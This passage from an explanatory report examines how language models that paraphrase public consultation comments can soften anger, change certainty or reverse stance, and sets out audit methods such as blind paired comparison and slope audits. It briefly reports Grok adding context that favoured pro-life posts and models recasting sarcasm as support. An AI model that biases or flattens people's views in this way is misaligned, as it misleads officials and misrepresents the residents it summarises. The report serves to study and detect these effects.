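The researchers also ran the model on a real network of 81,306 Twitter users, using an edit estimated from Gemma's results. When 60% of users had their posts about abortion edited, the long-run average opinion moved by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias, the largest effect over a range of settings. The shift was largest when opinion was almost evenly divided and the edits favoured the smaller side.

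The study simulated changes of mind on a real network. In the model, readers always move towards what they read, whereas a real opponent might find a gushing post irritating and become more opposed. The model also assumes that readers perceive opinions the way the classifiers score them.

X's "Explain this post" feature has the model Grok add context to people's posts without rewriting them. In a test on 78 posts about abortion, Grok supported the writer's stance more often when it was pro-life than when it was pro-choice, by about 24 percentage points. The bias was no longer statistically significant after the researchers removed a guideline to challenge mainstream narratives if necessary. A single line in a council's prompt could bias the output in a similar way without anyone intending it.

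### Summaries of thousands of opinions

Models often summarise participants' original comments. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested such summaries using 3,000 opinions from people in the United States, 300 on each of ten questions about subjects such as tipping, tariffs and refugees. Five models wrote 750 summaries of different subsets of these opinions. Another 4,500 people then each wrote their own opinion, rated one summary and compared it with a second. The researchers used these ratings and comparisons to train a small judge model, which scored summaries by 18 language models.

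The raters answered four questions about each summary:

- **Representativeness:** does it reflect the rater's perspective?
- **Informativeness:** how much useful information does it give?
- **Neutrality:** is it balanced and unbiased?
- **Policy approval:** would the rater approve of policymakers using it?

None of these covers how strongly people feel or how sure they are. Neutrality might even discourage reporting strong feelings, because "Many residents are furious about ten years of broken promises" could be accurate and still seem less balanced than "Some residents expressed concerns about delays."

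The raters also hadn't written any of the opinions in the summaries they judged, so they could tell whether a summary covered a view like theirs, but not whether it kept the force of something they had said. Researchers would have to show people summaries of their own comments to learn that.

The 18 models scored similarly, from 0.550 to 0.622 on the judge's 0-to-1 scale. One point on the raters' five-point scale equals 0.125 on the judge's scale, so the best and worst models differed by a little over half a point on the raters' scale.

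The clearest weakness was in representing minority views. The researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked people whether their opinion differed from most Americans'. Those who said yes were less well represented, by up to 0.08 on tariffs (about two thirds of a rating point) and about 0.02 on how AI had changed their lives. When software was used to identify people with unusual arguments instead, the gaps were 0.03 and 0.04, compared with at most 0.002 between randomly chosen groups.

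People who saw themselves as a minority often sounded unsure. One was undecided about tariffs and thought that "more data is needed". The researchers suggest that summaries overlook such opinions because people express them with less confidence. This fits the evidence that models tend to firm up tentative claims, but the researchers based their explanation on reading examples. The judge may also give a hesitant opinion a low score because no sentence in the summary clearly matches it. The judge's scores had a correlation of only about 0.48 with people's scores, although the next best model's correlation was about 0.20.

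All the summaries came from the original opinions, so the study can't show whether rewriting the opinions first would make matters worse. Testing this would require summaries of the same opinions with and without rewriting.

### Comments on US federal rules

US federal agencies publish proposed regulations, invite anyone to comment and must respond to significant comments. For *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million of these comments, submitted to 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026, and used language models to link them to individual provisions in the final rules.

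A comment's wording can matter directly because it may end up in the regulation. Among comments linked to a provision that the agency had changed, 10.8% contained wording that the final rule took up, compared with 26% of comments linked to newly added provisions. People who checked a sample of these cases confirmed 80% of them. The links don't prove that a comment caused the change, since the agency or another commenter may have thought of the same words. If a comment proposes that bus operators "must" give 30 days' notice before closing a stop, and a paraphrase changes this to "should", an agency that borrowed the paraphrase's wording would create a weaker duty than the commenter had asked for.

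*DOCKET* also tests language models, but on comments that they write themselves. The researchers gave several models a proposed rule, asked how it should change, and compared the answers with comments people had submitted. Only 5.1% of the models' claims opposed a proposal outright, compared with 30.4% of people's. GPT-5 mini recommended modifying the proposal in 85.9% of its claims, about twice the human rate. It argued from personal experience in 0.8% of its claims, compared with 5.8% for people, and about what is right or fair in 4.5%, compared with 26.6% for people.

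The results show that models write mild comments, mostly about procedure, when they have no commenter's view to preserve. The results are therefore not evidence about rewriting. The question also invited suggestions for changes. A rewrite that strays from its source might also become milder and more procedural, but the source should limit this somewhat.

Telling the models to write as a labour union or an advocacy group didn't help much, because they took a different side but kept arguing from much the same procedural and economic concerns. Real commenters had made only 18–30% of the models' points, while 65–82% of the models' stylistic features matched theirs. Spangher and colleagues conclude that the models sounded like public commenters without saying what those commenters cared about. Officials therefore can't tell whether a restated comment is faithful from how convincing it sounds.

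### What British government tools do with comments

Official documents describe four tools for processing consultation responses. *Consult*, a May 2025 record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), covers a tool for central government that was then still in testing. *Stress-testing an AI tool to explore its potential for faster local plans* (2026), a post by the housing ministry (MHCLG), describes two more. PlanAI processes comments on local plans, which set out where a council will allow building, and an "instant summarisation tool" works on comments as people submit them. *Lab Long Read* (2019), by Policy Lab, a government team that tries out new ways of making policy, describes a prototype.

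| Tool | What it does to a comment | What its developers or users checked |
|---|---|---|
| Consult | Labels it as for or against, and by topic | Relevance, agreement and themes |
| PlanAI | Tags its parts by policy, then summarises it with others | Time saved and quality of summaries |
| Instant summarisation tool | Summarises it before submission | No test reported |
| Policy Lab prototype | Labels it by emotion | User testing, with invented data on the screens |

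None of the reported checks covers strength of view or expressed intensity.

Consult classifies responses without rewriting them. A language model, GPT-4o at the time of the record, first decides whether each response agrees with the proposal. The record calls this sentiment analysis, but it measures stance. The model then lists the topics that come up, merges similar ones and removes evaluative language from them, leaving neutral entries such as "freedom of choice". Finally, it assigns each response to the topics it mentions. A shopkeeper who expects to go out of business and one who dislikes the extra paperwork could both end up under "disagrees" and "costs to business", and someone would have to read their original responses to see the difference.

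To test Consult, two policy advisers labelled 200 responses to each of three questions, and a senior adviser supplied the reference answers. Consult's agreement labels matched the senior adviser's about 85% of the time, as did the policy advisers' labels. Its theme labels matched 62% of the time, compared with 70–73% for the policy advisers. Such errors can bring a result closer to a tie even when they affect both sides equally. If 600 people support a proposal, 400 oppose it and the tool counts 15% of each group on the wrong side, the result becomes 570 to 430. The policy advisers' errors would distort the count similarly, so this isn't a reason to prefer counting by hand.

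For *How does the public feel about AI analysing UK government consultation responses?*, the innovation foundation Nesta discussed Consult with 144 members of the public. At the end, 60% felt positive about it and 18% felt negative, but many doubted that it could handle emotional language, regional slang or sarcasm. The discussions didn't test the tool, but the experiments on irony and dialect suggest that these doubts are reasonable.

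PlanAI labels the parts of a comment that concern housing, climate change or another policy, and then summarises everything people said about each policy or site. In its first trial, it took 16 minutes to summarise three consultations that had taken officers 18.5 hours. Five more planning authorities then tested it. MHCLG's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) reports efficiency gains of around 90%, although preparing the data and repeating runs took some authorities two to three weeks.

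According to the same post, PlanAI gives an impartial account of all responses, without advice, recommendations or "weighting of views". The project team consider this a strength, and residents would have good reason to object if software decided whose objection counted for more. But a summary can report how strong views are without weighting them. For example, "Four residents wrote that they would have to move" conveys strength and leaves officials to decide what to do about it. Some early reports didn't even distinguish issues that many people had raised from those that few had, until the team adjusted the tool.

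The instant summarisation tool comes closest to a rewrite step. Greater Cambridge's planning service has used it in its local plan consultation, where respondents can amend the summary of their comment before it goes to the councils. If a summary changed "furious" to "concerned", for example, the resident could change it back. MHCLG doesn't report how many people amended their summaries, or whether those who accepted them had checked the tone. In the most recent consultation, respondents could also opt out of AI summarising, and about 5% did.

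Unlike Consult, which uses neutral topics, Policy Lab's prototype sorted responses by the psychologist Robert Plutchik's eight basic emotions, including anger, fear, sadness and trust. Policy Lab thought officials would benefit from knowing where reactions became angry, because anger may need a different response from other negative emotions. It also hoped managers could use the results to support staff working on upsetting topics.

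Sorting comments by emotion would have kept a distinction that a for-or-against label loses. The bus comment would go under anger, and the dialysis comment perhaps under fear. But an emotion label doesn't show how strong the feeling is either. Plutchik's scheme separates annoyance, anger and rage, whereas the prototype's eight categories would put all three together. The prototype's screens showed invented data, so it provides no evidence that software could have sorted real responses correctly.

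### When changing the wording helps

The best evidence for rephrasing comes from conversations. In *Leveraging AI for Democratic Discourse* (2023), Lisa Argyle, Christopher Bail and colleagues paired more than 1,500 Americans who disagreed about gun regulation and had them chat online. In some pairs, GPT-3 suggested ways for one person to reword a message before sending it. The suggestions restated the other person's point, acknowledged their feelings or made the message more polite. Writers could send a suggestion, edit it or ignore them all, and they accepted about two thirds.

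The partners of people who received suggestions rated the conversation more highly and became more willing to respect opponents' right to their views. Participants' positions on guns did not change systematically. This is somewhat reassuring about the simulated networks, in which edited messages repeatedly shift opinions, but a single conversation is a weak test of a process that takes many rounds. GPT-3 is also several generations old, and a current model might write more persuasive suggestions.

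The result doesn't transfer easily to a system that rewrites comments before officials read them. In the experiment, writers saw each suggestion and chose whether to use it, and politeness helped because the reader was an opponent who might otherwise have stopped listening. An official has a duty to read the comment whatever its tone, and wants to learn from it. The experiment is better evidence for offering residents suggestions before they post in a discussion forum.

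*AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024), by Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues, describes the Habermas Machine, a system that writes a statement for a whole group. A few people each write an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. One model drafts several group statements, and another predicts how each person would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings to choose a statement, the participants criticise it, and the system revises it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The revised statements also incorporated criticisms from the minority.

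Participants in a deliberation system can object when the statement misrepresents them, but residents in a consultation can't object to a paraphrase they never see. Rankings don't record how strongly participants feel, so someone who slightly prefers statement A and someone who finds statement B intolerable may both rank A first. Participants can say in their written criticisms that a point is unacceptable, but whether the statement reflects this depends on how the model handles forceful language. A common statement is meant to be acceptable to everyone, so it is reasonable for it to sound milder than its angriest contributor. The problem arises when officials treat it as a record of how people felt before they compromised.

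Negotiation research shows that people can use anger to judge how far someone will compromise. In *The Interpersonal Effects of Anger and Happiness in Negotiations* (2004), Gerben van Kleef, Carsten De Dreu and Antony Manstead had people negotiate the sale of mobile phones by computer. The buyer was really a program that made everyone the same offers, and only the emotions in its messages varied. People conceded more to an angry buyer than to a happy one because they inferred that the angry buyer had less room to give way. The effect disappeared when the buyer was making large concessions.

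No language model rewrote anything in this study, and selling phones differs greatly from planning a bus route. But the study is strong evidence that changing the emotional tone alone can change what a reader is willing to give up. Whether softening the anger would help depends on whether the anger was informative. The program had no feelings and no limit to protect, so the people who gave way to it were conceding to a bluff, and removing the anger would have protected them. If there had been a real limit, such as the landowner's, removing the anger would have hidden it.

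### Demonstrated and plausible harm

No experiment has yet shown a council or agency making a different decision because a model rewrote participants' comments. The evidence is stronger for some of the steps that could lead to a different decision than for others.

Reversing a commenter's stance is the harm that requires the fewest further assumptions. Models sometimes turn an ironic or blunt comment into support for the other side, as they did with the mocking post about melting ice, and any count of the restated comments is then wrong. It is uncertain how often this happens with ordinary comments on buses or housing, where models may have weaker leanings than on abortion or feminism.

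Softening a comment does harm only if someone would have used its original intensity. In the test with hateful comments described earlier, softer wording changed how severe the comments seemed to readers, but not how accurately they decided. A planning officer might also make the same decision after reading "dissatisfied" as after reading "DONE waiting", either because the law settles the matter or because officers already assume that people who write to the council are annoyed. Softening is more likely to do harm when comments are used to rank priorities or identify what participants would refuse to accept.

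The least certain harm is that a bias could spread through a network. For that to happen, participants would have to read one another's rewritten comments, be swayed by them and keep writing through the same model. So far the evidence that a bias grows this way comes from equations and simulated users.

A rewrite can spoil the council's reply even if it doesn't change the decision. A resident who complained of ten years of broken promises has good reason to think that nobody read the comment if officials reject the shuttle and thank them for "sharing concerns about delays".

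## How to detect a change in strength or tone

The easiest way to check a thousand paraphrases is to have software compare each one with its original. Common software checks can find a paraphrase about the wrong subject, but they easily miss the change when "I am DONE waiting" becomes "I am dissatisfied".

### Checks that compare meaning

Van Nuenen took his rewrites' high similarity scores, 0.84 to 0.90, as confirmation that the models had mainly changed the form of the stories, not their content. But the program that produced the scores, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, hardly registers whether a sentence is favourable or hostile. Moghadasi (2026), in *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind*, tested it and ten similar programs on sentences from film reviews. For each program he calculated

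gap = average similarity of two sentences with the same sentiment − average similarity of two sentences with opposite sentiments

For van Nuenen's program, the gap was 0.015 on one set of reviews and 0.008 on the other. No program's gap exceeded 0.064.

Moghadasi attributes this to developers training these programs on pairs of texts that share a topic, such as a title and its article. "This film is superb" and "this film is dreadful" have the same topic and nearly the same words, so the training gives them similar vectors. The vectors still contain sentiment, which a simple classifier could detect in those from van Nuenen's program with 77.4% accuracy. But sentiment accounts for so little of the variation between vectors that it barely affects their similarity.

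These tests compared praise with criticism. "I am DONE waiting" and "I am dissatisfied" are both criticism, so a similarity score is presumably even less likely to separate them. Hedges and negations can also have little effect on the score of a long sentence. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives two versions of a sentence about university grants, one with funding that "may be available" and one with funding that "may very well be available". Their similarity was 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98. If an organiser accepted every paraphrase that scored above 0.9, a paraphrase of a long comment about the bus might pass even if it changed "would help" to "would not help".

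Another kind of program checks whether one text follows logically from another. Inoshita used one on his neutralised news texts, and 95.1% passed. But this check can't detect softening, because a weak statement usually follows from a strong one. The first sentence of the bus paraphrase should pass, for example, because anyone who is done waiting after ten years is dissatisfied with the delays.

A program that tests whether a paraphrase follows from the original would be more useful in reverse. "I am dissatisfied with the delays" doesn't imply that anyone promised a bus or that ten years have passed, so a good program should report that the original doesn't follow from the paraphrase. In the usual direction, it should flag the shuttle sentence, since "maybe a shuttle would help" doesn't imply that one would. An organiser who already has such a program could run it both ways on each sentence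 to find lost facts and hedges, though it would still reveal little about the loss of "damn".

### Checks that score tone

Emotion dictionaries count the "great" in a sarcastic "Oh great" as positive, so a paraphrase that drops the sarcasm appears to remove some of the resident's happiness. A dictionary may also list "damn" as negative, even when the swearing is friendly. If a model then rewrites "Damn, the new driver is lovely" as "The new driver is lovely", the count shows a fall in hostility, although the original comment wasn't hostile.

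Some dictionaries distinguish strong words from weak ones. *Word Affect Intensities* (2017) describes the NRC Affect Intensity Lexicon, which scores words for how much anger, fear, joy or sadness they convey. Scores calculated separately from two halves of the annotators' answers had a correlation of about 0.91. The lexicon can therefore help show that a model has replaced "furious" with a weaker word like "annoyed". But it gives "furious" the same score in "I'm not furious" as in "I'm furious", and it doesn't account for capitals, irony or facts that convey strong feeling, such as having waited ten years.

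Classifiers that read a whole text have other problems. The one Inoshita used had to divide each text's score among six emotions, with no neutral option. When neutral rewriting reduced the average anger score, the joy score rose from 0.37 to 0.42. Inoshita explains that the score lost from anger had to be reassigned to other emotions, and that the classifier matched neutral wording most closely with joy. A softened bus comment could similarly score as happier than the original.

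Classifiers that score certainty one text at a time tend to give scores so close to the maximum that there is little room to show an increase. Belem and colleagues tested several on scientific findings whose certainty they had raised or lowered. One classifier gave 0.997 out of 1 to a finding that "suggested" something was important, and 0.999 to a version that said the findings "strongly support" it. The classifiers were fairly good at detecting a loss of certainty but usually missed an increase.

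Such a classifier might detect that the bus paraphrase had lost "maybe" and "I don't know", because the original is plainly tentative. It would probably miss a further change from "A shuttle would help" to "A shuttle would definitely help", since the first sentence would already score near the maximum. Asking a language model for a certainty score doesn't solve this. GPT-5.4 nano often gave the same score to two sentences that differed by a word such as "strongly" or "potentially". Belem and colleagues think this is because the model had nothing to compare each sentence with.

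### Blind paired comparison

Their solution was to show a model both texts at once. The method works like this:

1. Present the original and the rewrite as "Text A" and "Text B", without revealing which is which.
2. Ask which one states its main finding more confidently. The possible answers are clearly A, slightly A, no clear difference, slightly B and clearly B. The judge, GPT-5.4 mini, had to explain its reasoning before answering.
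3. Swap the texts and ask again.
4. Convert both answers back to "original" and "rewrite". If they match, keep that answer. If both favour the same text but one does so more strongly, keep the weaker answer. If they favour different texts, flag the pair as inconsistent and count it as no change.
5. Record the result on a scale from −2 (original clearly more certain) to +2 (rewrite clearly more certain).

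Suppose the judge compares "Maybe a shuttle would help, I don't know" with the rewrite, "A shuttle would help." With the original first, it answers "clearly B". With the rewrite first, it answers "slightly A". The judge chose the rewrite both times, so the pair gets the weaker of the two scores, +1. If it had answered "slightly B" both times, the pair would count as unchanged, because the judge would have chosen whichever text came second.

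The judge gave contradictory answers for 7–13% of scientific paraphrases and 10–18% of news rewrites, depending on which model wrote them. It tended to examine the second text more thoroughly and sometimes found hedges there that it had missed in the first. When Belem and colleagues gave the contradictory cases to a stronger model, it called half of them ties and failed to resolve another third, so it seems reasonable to count contradictory cases as unchanged.

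The question about a main finding suits a sentence from a research paper, but the bus comment has several points, and the rewrite made one milder and another firmer. An organiser would have to match the original and rewritten sentences about the shuttle before asking which is more certain.

### What people agree on

To check the judge, Belem and colleagues had people compare 240 pairs of the same kind. They recruited 138 people and kept the 129 who passed checks on attention and effort. Each person compared 20 pairs, so each pair received about 11 answers on average.

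The participants didn't agree much. Their agreement was about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Each person's answers typically had a correlation of 0.34 with the average of everyone else's, while the model's answers had a correlation of 0.47 with the human average.

The model was therefore a better guide to the group's opinion than one randomly chosen participant. This is an easy standard to meet, because a single person's answers are very noisy. The participants were also easier to agree with than residents would be, because they all had a degree and had to give the majority's answer to at least four of five practice questions to take part.

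Averaging several people's answers makes the measurement more reliable. If r is the reliability of one person's answers, the reliability of the average of k people's answers is

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If we treat the agreement of 0.25 as r, which is only roughly right, the average rating has a reliability of 0.63 with five people and 0.80 with twelve. One official's opinion that a paraphrase "sounds about right" is therefore very weak evidence, but the average rating from a dozen people is fairly good evidence.

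Low agreement also means that a model judge can't show that a particular resident's comment is unchanged. The judge can still help estimate whether rewriting tends to make comments firmer across a whole consultation, because random errors in the two directions largely cancel out. They don't cancel out in a count of changed comments, because an error in either direction adds to the count.

In early tests, Belem and colleagues had models edit scientific findings to raise, lower or preserve their certainty, then tried a simpler version of the judge on 100 pairs of each kind. It identified 91 of the increases and 99 of the decreases. Among the pairs meant to be equally certain, it reported nine increases and four decreases. Some of these changes may have been real, since people also disagreed about such pairs.

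Suppose that the judge has the same error rates in a consultation and reports a change in 300 of 1,000 comments. If p is the true proportion of changed comments, it catches about 95% of those and wrongly flags 13% of the rest:

0.95p + 0.13(1 − p) = 0.30

This gives p ≈ 0.21, so about 210 comments really changed. If the real changes are subtler than the planted ones, they would be harder to catch and the true number would be higher. An organiser should include some pairs of residents' comments that are equally certain to estimate the false alarm rate, because the rate for scientific findings may not apply.

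### Extending the comparison to force and anger

Belem and colleagues tested their model judge only on certainty. The same method could probably measure expressed intensity and anger, but an organiser would need to compare the model's answers with people's again before relying on them.

For each pair, the judge should say separately which text sounds more forceful, which writer sounds angrier, and which writer sounds surer of a named claim. If the only question were "Which is stronger?", the judge might answer "no clear difference" for the bus paraphrase, because its softer complaint and firmer shuttle proposal could offset each other.

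It would also help to ask of each text separately who the writer is angry with and why. For the original bus comment, the answer should mention whoever has been promising the bus for ten years. The paraphrase shows only that the writer is dissatisfied with delays.

Raters may be able to guess which text is the rewrite even when the texts are unlabelled. If one text says "damn" and the other says "dissatisfied", anyone can guess that the second is the rewrite, and a person or model that expects rewrites to be milder may judge it milder for that reason. The organiser can reduce this problem by adding pairs in which the original is polite and the rewrite is blunt.

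Paired comparison also gives only a rough idea of how much a comment changed. To measure how much rewriting has narrowed the range of strength across a whole set of comments, an organiser needs a score for each text. The simplest way is to ask readers to rate how forceful each text sounds from 1 to 5, but people use such scales differently, so one reader's 4 may be another's 3.

Best-worst scaling avoids some of this. Readers see four comments and choose the most forceful and the least forceful. *Emotion Intensities in Tweets* (2017) notes that these two choices settle five of the six possible comparisons. If A is the most forceful and D the least, only the order of B and C remains unknown. A comment's score is the share of times readers chose it as most forceful minus the share of times they chose it as least forceful.

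*Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017) compared the two methods using judgements of how positive or negative 3,207 terms were. With the same number of judgements, the correlation between two halves of the data was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. Best-worst scaling reached 0.95 with about 30% as many judgements. Whole comments are harder to judge than single terms, so the advantage may differ for comments.

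Auditors must put the originals and rewrites in the same pool, but no comment must appear in the same set of four as its own rewrite. If the rewrites appeared only in sets without originals, readers would still have to choose the most forceful one in each set, so the scores would spread out even if every rewrite sounded almost equally mild.

*Emotion Intensities in Tweets* used best-worst scaling to build collections of tweets scored for anger, fear, joy and sadness. *You are an expert annotator* (2024), a paper on having language models make the best-worst choices, describes a later extension called Affect-in-Tweets. An organiser could use these collections to test whether a model ranks angry texts in roughly the same order as people.

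A model that passes that test may still misjudge consultation comments. The tweets have no scores for certainty or for how much an outcome matters to the writer. An emotion word in a hashtag also often made a tweet seem more intense, but a resident complaining on a council form has to show anger without hashtags.

### A slope audit

Once readers have scored a sample of originals and rewrites, a simple calculation shows whether the range has narrowed. Suppose that five originals have ratings for forcefulness of 1 to 5, and that other readers rate their rewrites as follows:

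| | Comment A | Comment B | Comment C | Comment D | Comment E | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3.00 |
| Rewrite | 2.4 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 2.92 |

After rewriting, the gap between the mildest and most forceful comments has shrunk from four points to one. An organiser who compared only the averages would miss this, because they are almost the same before and after.

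The slope of the line that best fits the five points measures this using all the comments. If x is a comment's original rating and y is its rewrite's rating, with averages x̄ and ȳ, then

slope = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)²

The top of the fraction is

(−2 × −0.52) + (−1 × −0.32) + (0 × 0.08) + (1 × 0.28) + (2 × 0.48) = 2.6

The denominator is 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 10, so the slope is 0.26. For each extra point of force in the original, the rewrite has about a quarter of a point more. A slope of 1 would mean that rewriting had preserved the differences in force between comments, and a slope of 0 would mean that a rewrite's force was unrelated to the original's.

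The slope doesn't detect every change, so the organiser also needs to compare the averages. If a model made every comment exactly one point milder, the slope would still be 1, but the average would fall by one point.

### Why a faithful rewrite can score below 1

Noise in the ratings flattens the slope even if the rewriting changes nothing, because of the regression to the mean described earlier. A comment that got a 5 partly by luck will tend to get a lower rating from the next readers, and one that got a 1 partly by luck will tend to get a higher rating.

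The size of the effect depends on how much of the variation in the ratings is real. Suppose the comments' true strengths have a variance of 2, as they would if they were spread evenly over the values 1 to 5. If random error adds a variance of 0.5, a perfectly faithful rewrite would have an expected slope of

2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8

An organiser can estimate the baseline slope without knowing the comments' true strength, by having a second group of readers rate some of the originals again, unchanged. The baseline is the slope of the second ratings against the first. The organiser should mix the unchanged comments in with the rewrites so that readers use the scale the same way for both. The second group must be different people, because someone who remembered giving a comment a 5 might repeat it and make the ratings look more reliable than they are.

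Dividing the observed slope by the baseline corrects for the noise. If the baseline is 0.8, the slope in the example becomes

0.26 / 0.8 = 0.325

The rewriting would still have removed about two thirds of the differences. If the observed slope were 0.75 instead, it would become 0.94, and noisy ratings would explain almost all of the apparent narrowing.

A baseline of 0.8 is plausible for angry comments. *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017) reports a correlation of 0.797 between two sets of anger scores for the same tweets, each based on a different part of the annotators' answers. If both sets of scores vary equally, the slope equals the correlation. Anger was somewhat harder to judge than the other emotions. Scores based on all the answers would be more reliable.

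### Repeating the audit for each dialect

An overall slope can hide a much greater loss in one group's comments, so the organiser should repeat the audit for, say, comments in African American English and comments in standard English. Each group needs its own baseline. Suppose the results are:

| Group | Slope for rewrites | Baseline | Corrected slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
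| AAE | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The rewriting removed the same proportion of the differences from both groups. The first column makes the model appear to narrow AAE comments more only because the readers agreed less about how forceful those comments were. If the organiser had used a shared baseline of 0.8, they would have blamed the model for the readers' inconsistency.

The baseline accounts only for inconsistent ratings, though. If most readers miss the emphasis in "They BEEN cut that route", they will miss it both times, so their ratings will look reliable and a flat paraphrase will seem as forceful as the original. The readers of AAE comments should therefore include people who speak AAE. An automatic judge would need a separate check against those readers, since classifiers can mistake dialect for offensiveness.

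The groups' average changes matter too. If every AAE comment became one point milder and every standard-English comment stayed the same, both slopes would be 1, even though the rewriting had weakened one group's case.

These estimates are uncertain for small groups. If the baseline is 0.8 and a group has 30 comments, the slope for a faithful rewrite could easily differ from the baseline by 0.2 in either direction. With 200 comments, the margin would be about 0.08. If a consultation has only a dozen comments in a dialect, a speaker of that dialect could more sensibly compare each paraphrase with its original.

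### Comments with planted strength

In the audit, readers have to judge how forceful real comments are. An organiser can avoid part of this difficulty by writing test comments whose order is known in advance. For example:

> The 14 was late again. It's a bit annoying.

> The 14 was late again. It's really annoying.

> The 14 was late again. I am absolutely FURIOUS.

An organiser can test the rewrite step on three comments that give the same facts with different strength of feeling. If all three come back as "The 14 bus was late again, which is frustrating", the step has erased the difference, and the organiser can see this without a rating scale. A similar set for certainty could begin with "Maybe the driver skips our stop" and end with "I know the driver skips our stop". The test is good at catching this kind of flattening, and the organiser can run it before the consultation opens.

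The organiser could also write each set in more than one dialect to see whether the model flattens one more than the others. A speaker of each dialect should write or check its version, because a caricature wouldn't show how the model treats the real dialect.

Small edits can create such sets. Belem and colleagues usually needed to change only two to four words to make a finding more or less certain. Three of them then checked 150 of the pairs by hand. They agreed well about the pairs in which certainty was meant to change (about 0.74) but poorly about those in which it wasn't (about 0.22), which suggests that it is easier to create a difference in certainty than to be sure that there is none.

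Invented comments are tidier than real ones, so a model that correctly handles "absolutely FURIOUS" in an invented comment may still miss sarcasm, or the anger of a resident who lists every date the bus didn't come.

### Running the analysis on both versions

An organiser can check whether a change in wording affects what officials see by putting the originals and the rewrites through the same grouping and summarising, then comparing the results. The comparison should use whatever officials will rely on, such as the ranking of priorities, the totals for and against, or a list of things residents say they won't accept. If the dialysis clinic ranks first using the originals but fourth using the rewrites, the rewriting has affected the advice the council receives.

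Language models can also give different results when they process the same text twice. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) show how to allow for this. They gave four models 2,939 personal dilemmas from Reddit and asked who was at fault. They then changed one thing about each story and asked again. Some changes were trivial, such as a different location. Others added a cue, such as a sentence expressing the narrator's self-doubt, and others retold the story from another point of view.

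When the models judged the same story again, their verdicts changed 4–13% of the time. Trivial edits to the story changed 7.5% of verdicts, which this ordinary variation could explain. Changing the point of view changed 24.3%. The researchers told the model that edited the stories to preserve the moral conflict, and two people who checked 100 of the edited stories agreed that it had.

For a consultation, the organiser would run the analysis twice on the original comments and once on the rewrites. Suppose the software assigns each comment to high, medium or low priority, and 9% of comments change category between the two runs on the originals. If 10% change between the originals and the rewrites, there is little sign that rewriting matters. If 25% change, it probably does. More runs would give a better estimate, and the organiser should also check whether the changes mostly go in one direction.

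Everything except the comments has to stay the same. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, the verdicts depended heavily on how the researchers asked for them, for example on whether the model had to explain its verdict before or after giving it, and agreement between different formats was only 67.6%. If an organiser used slightly different prompts for the originals and the rewrites, the prompts alone could account for a large difference. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also excluded the model that had edited the stories from the judging, in case it favoured its own text. An organiser should likewise exclude the model that rewrites the comments.

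A difference between the two results doesn't prove that the rewrites are less accurate than the originals. If the software handles dialect badly, it may have misclassified the originals and classified the rewrites correctly. Somebody needs to read the comments that changed category and decide which result was right.

Getting the same results from the original and rewritten comments does not show that the rewriting lost nothing. A summariser that ignores anger will produce the same summary of "DONE waiting" and "dissatisfied". The rewriting makes no difference to that summary, but only because the summariser would have dropped the anger anyway.

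### Asking the writers

All the tests so far depend on what somebody can infer from a text. Only the writer knows how much the bus matters to them, and whether "maybe" expressed doubt or tact. The organiser can ask for this on the comment form, with two questions:

- How much does the outcome matter to you, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (extremely)?
- If your comment suggests something or reports a fact, how sure are you about it?

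These questions should come before the writer sees a rewrite, so that its milder or firmer wording doesn't influence the answers.

Writers' ratings of how much the outcome matters to them can show whether the wording of their comments carried any information about strength of view. One group of readers sees the originals and guesses how much the outcome matters to each writer, and another group does the same with the rewrites. If the guesses correlate with the writers' ratings at 0.5 for the originals and 0.2 for the rewrites, the rewriting has removed useful signs of strength. If the correlation is only 0.1 for the originals, their wording carried little information about strength, and the organiser should rely on the writers' ratings instead of anyone's reading of tone.

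This test should also catch a paraphrase of the landowner's refusal that stays just as calm but leaves out "No offer will change that".

The organiser can then show writers the rewrite and ask separately whether the facts are right, whether it sounds weaker or stronger than they intended, and whether it makes them sound more or less sure. If asked only whether it says what they meant, they could too easily say yes out of politeness. The resident who sarcastically wrote "Genius move" about closing the clinic stop would immediately see that a model had wrongly recorded them as a supporter. Other readers might miss the mistake, especially if they saw only the paraphrase.

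Writers can overlook problems too. The trial of essay writing showed that people whose text sounds less like them can be as satisfied with it as other writers are with theirs. Someone may also approve a polite version because it seems more likely to impress the council, which is a reasonable choice but doesn't show that the rewrite is as forceful as the original. The organiser should therefore ask writers specifically whether the two versions match in force.

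People who reply may differ from those who don't. If the residents most fed up with the council ignore its follow-up questions, the replies will come mainly from people whose comments were mild to begin with, and the rewrites will look more faithful than they are. The organiser can check for this by comparing the original comments of the two groups.

Residents may also exaggerate if they think a rating of 10 will get them a bus stop. If the organiser is using the ratings only to check the rewrites, they can truthfully tell residents that the ratings won't affect the decision. If the council plans to use the ratings in its decision, it could give people a limited number of points to allocate, as in the voting schemes described earlier.

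## What reduces the loss

The easiest remedy is to tell the model what to keep. Belem and colleagues tried this on their scientific findings, adding three instructions to the prompt one at a time: keep the meaning intact, add nothing the source doesn't support, and keep the certainty of the original. With all three, the share of paraphrases whose certainty changed fell from 50.6% to 40.1%, averaged across models. For news-style rewrites, it fell from 64.3% to 41.9%.

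The instructions about meaning and unsupported content reduced upward and downward shifts in certainty about equally. Only the instruction about certainty corrected the imbalance between them. With all three instructions, 19.4% of paraphrases sounded firmer than the original, down from 26.7%, and about 21% sounded more tentative, down from about 24%. The models therefore still changed the certainty of about two in five sentences.

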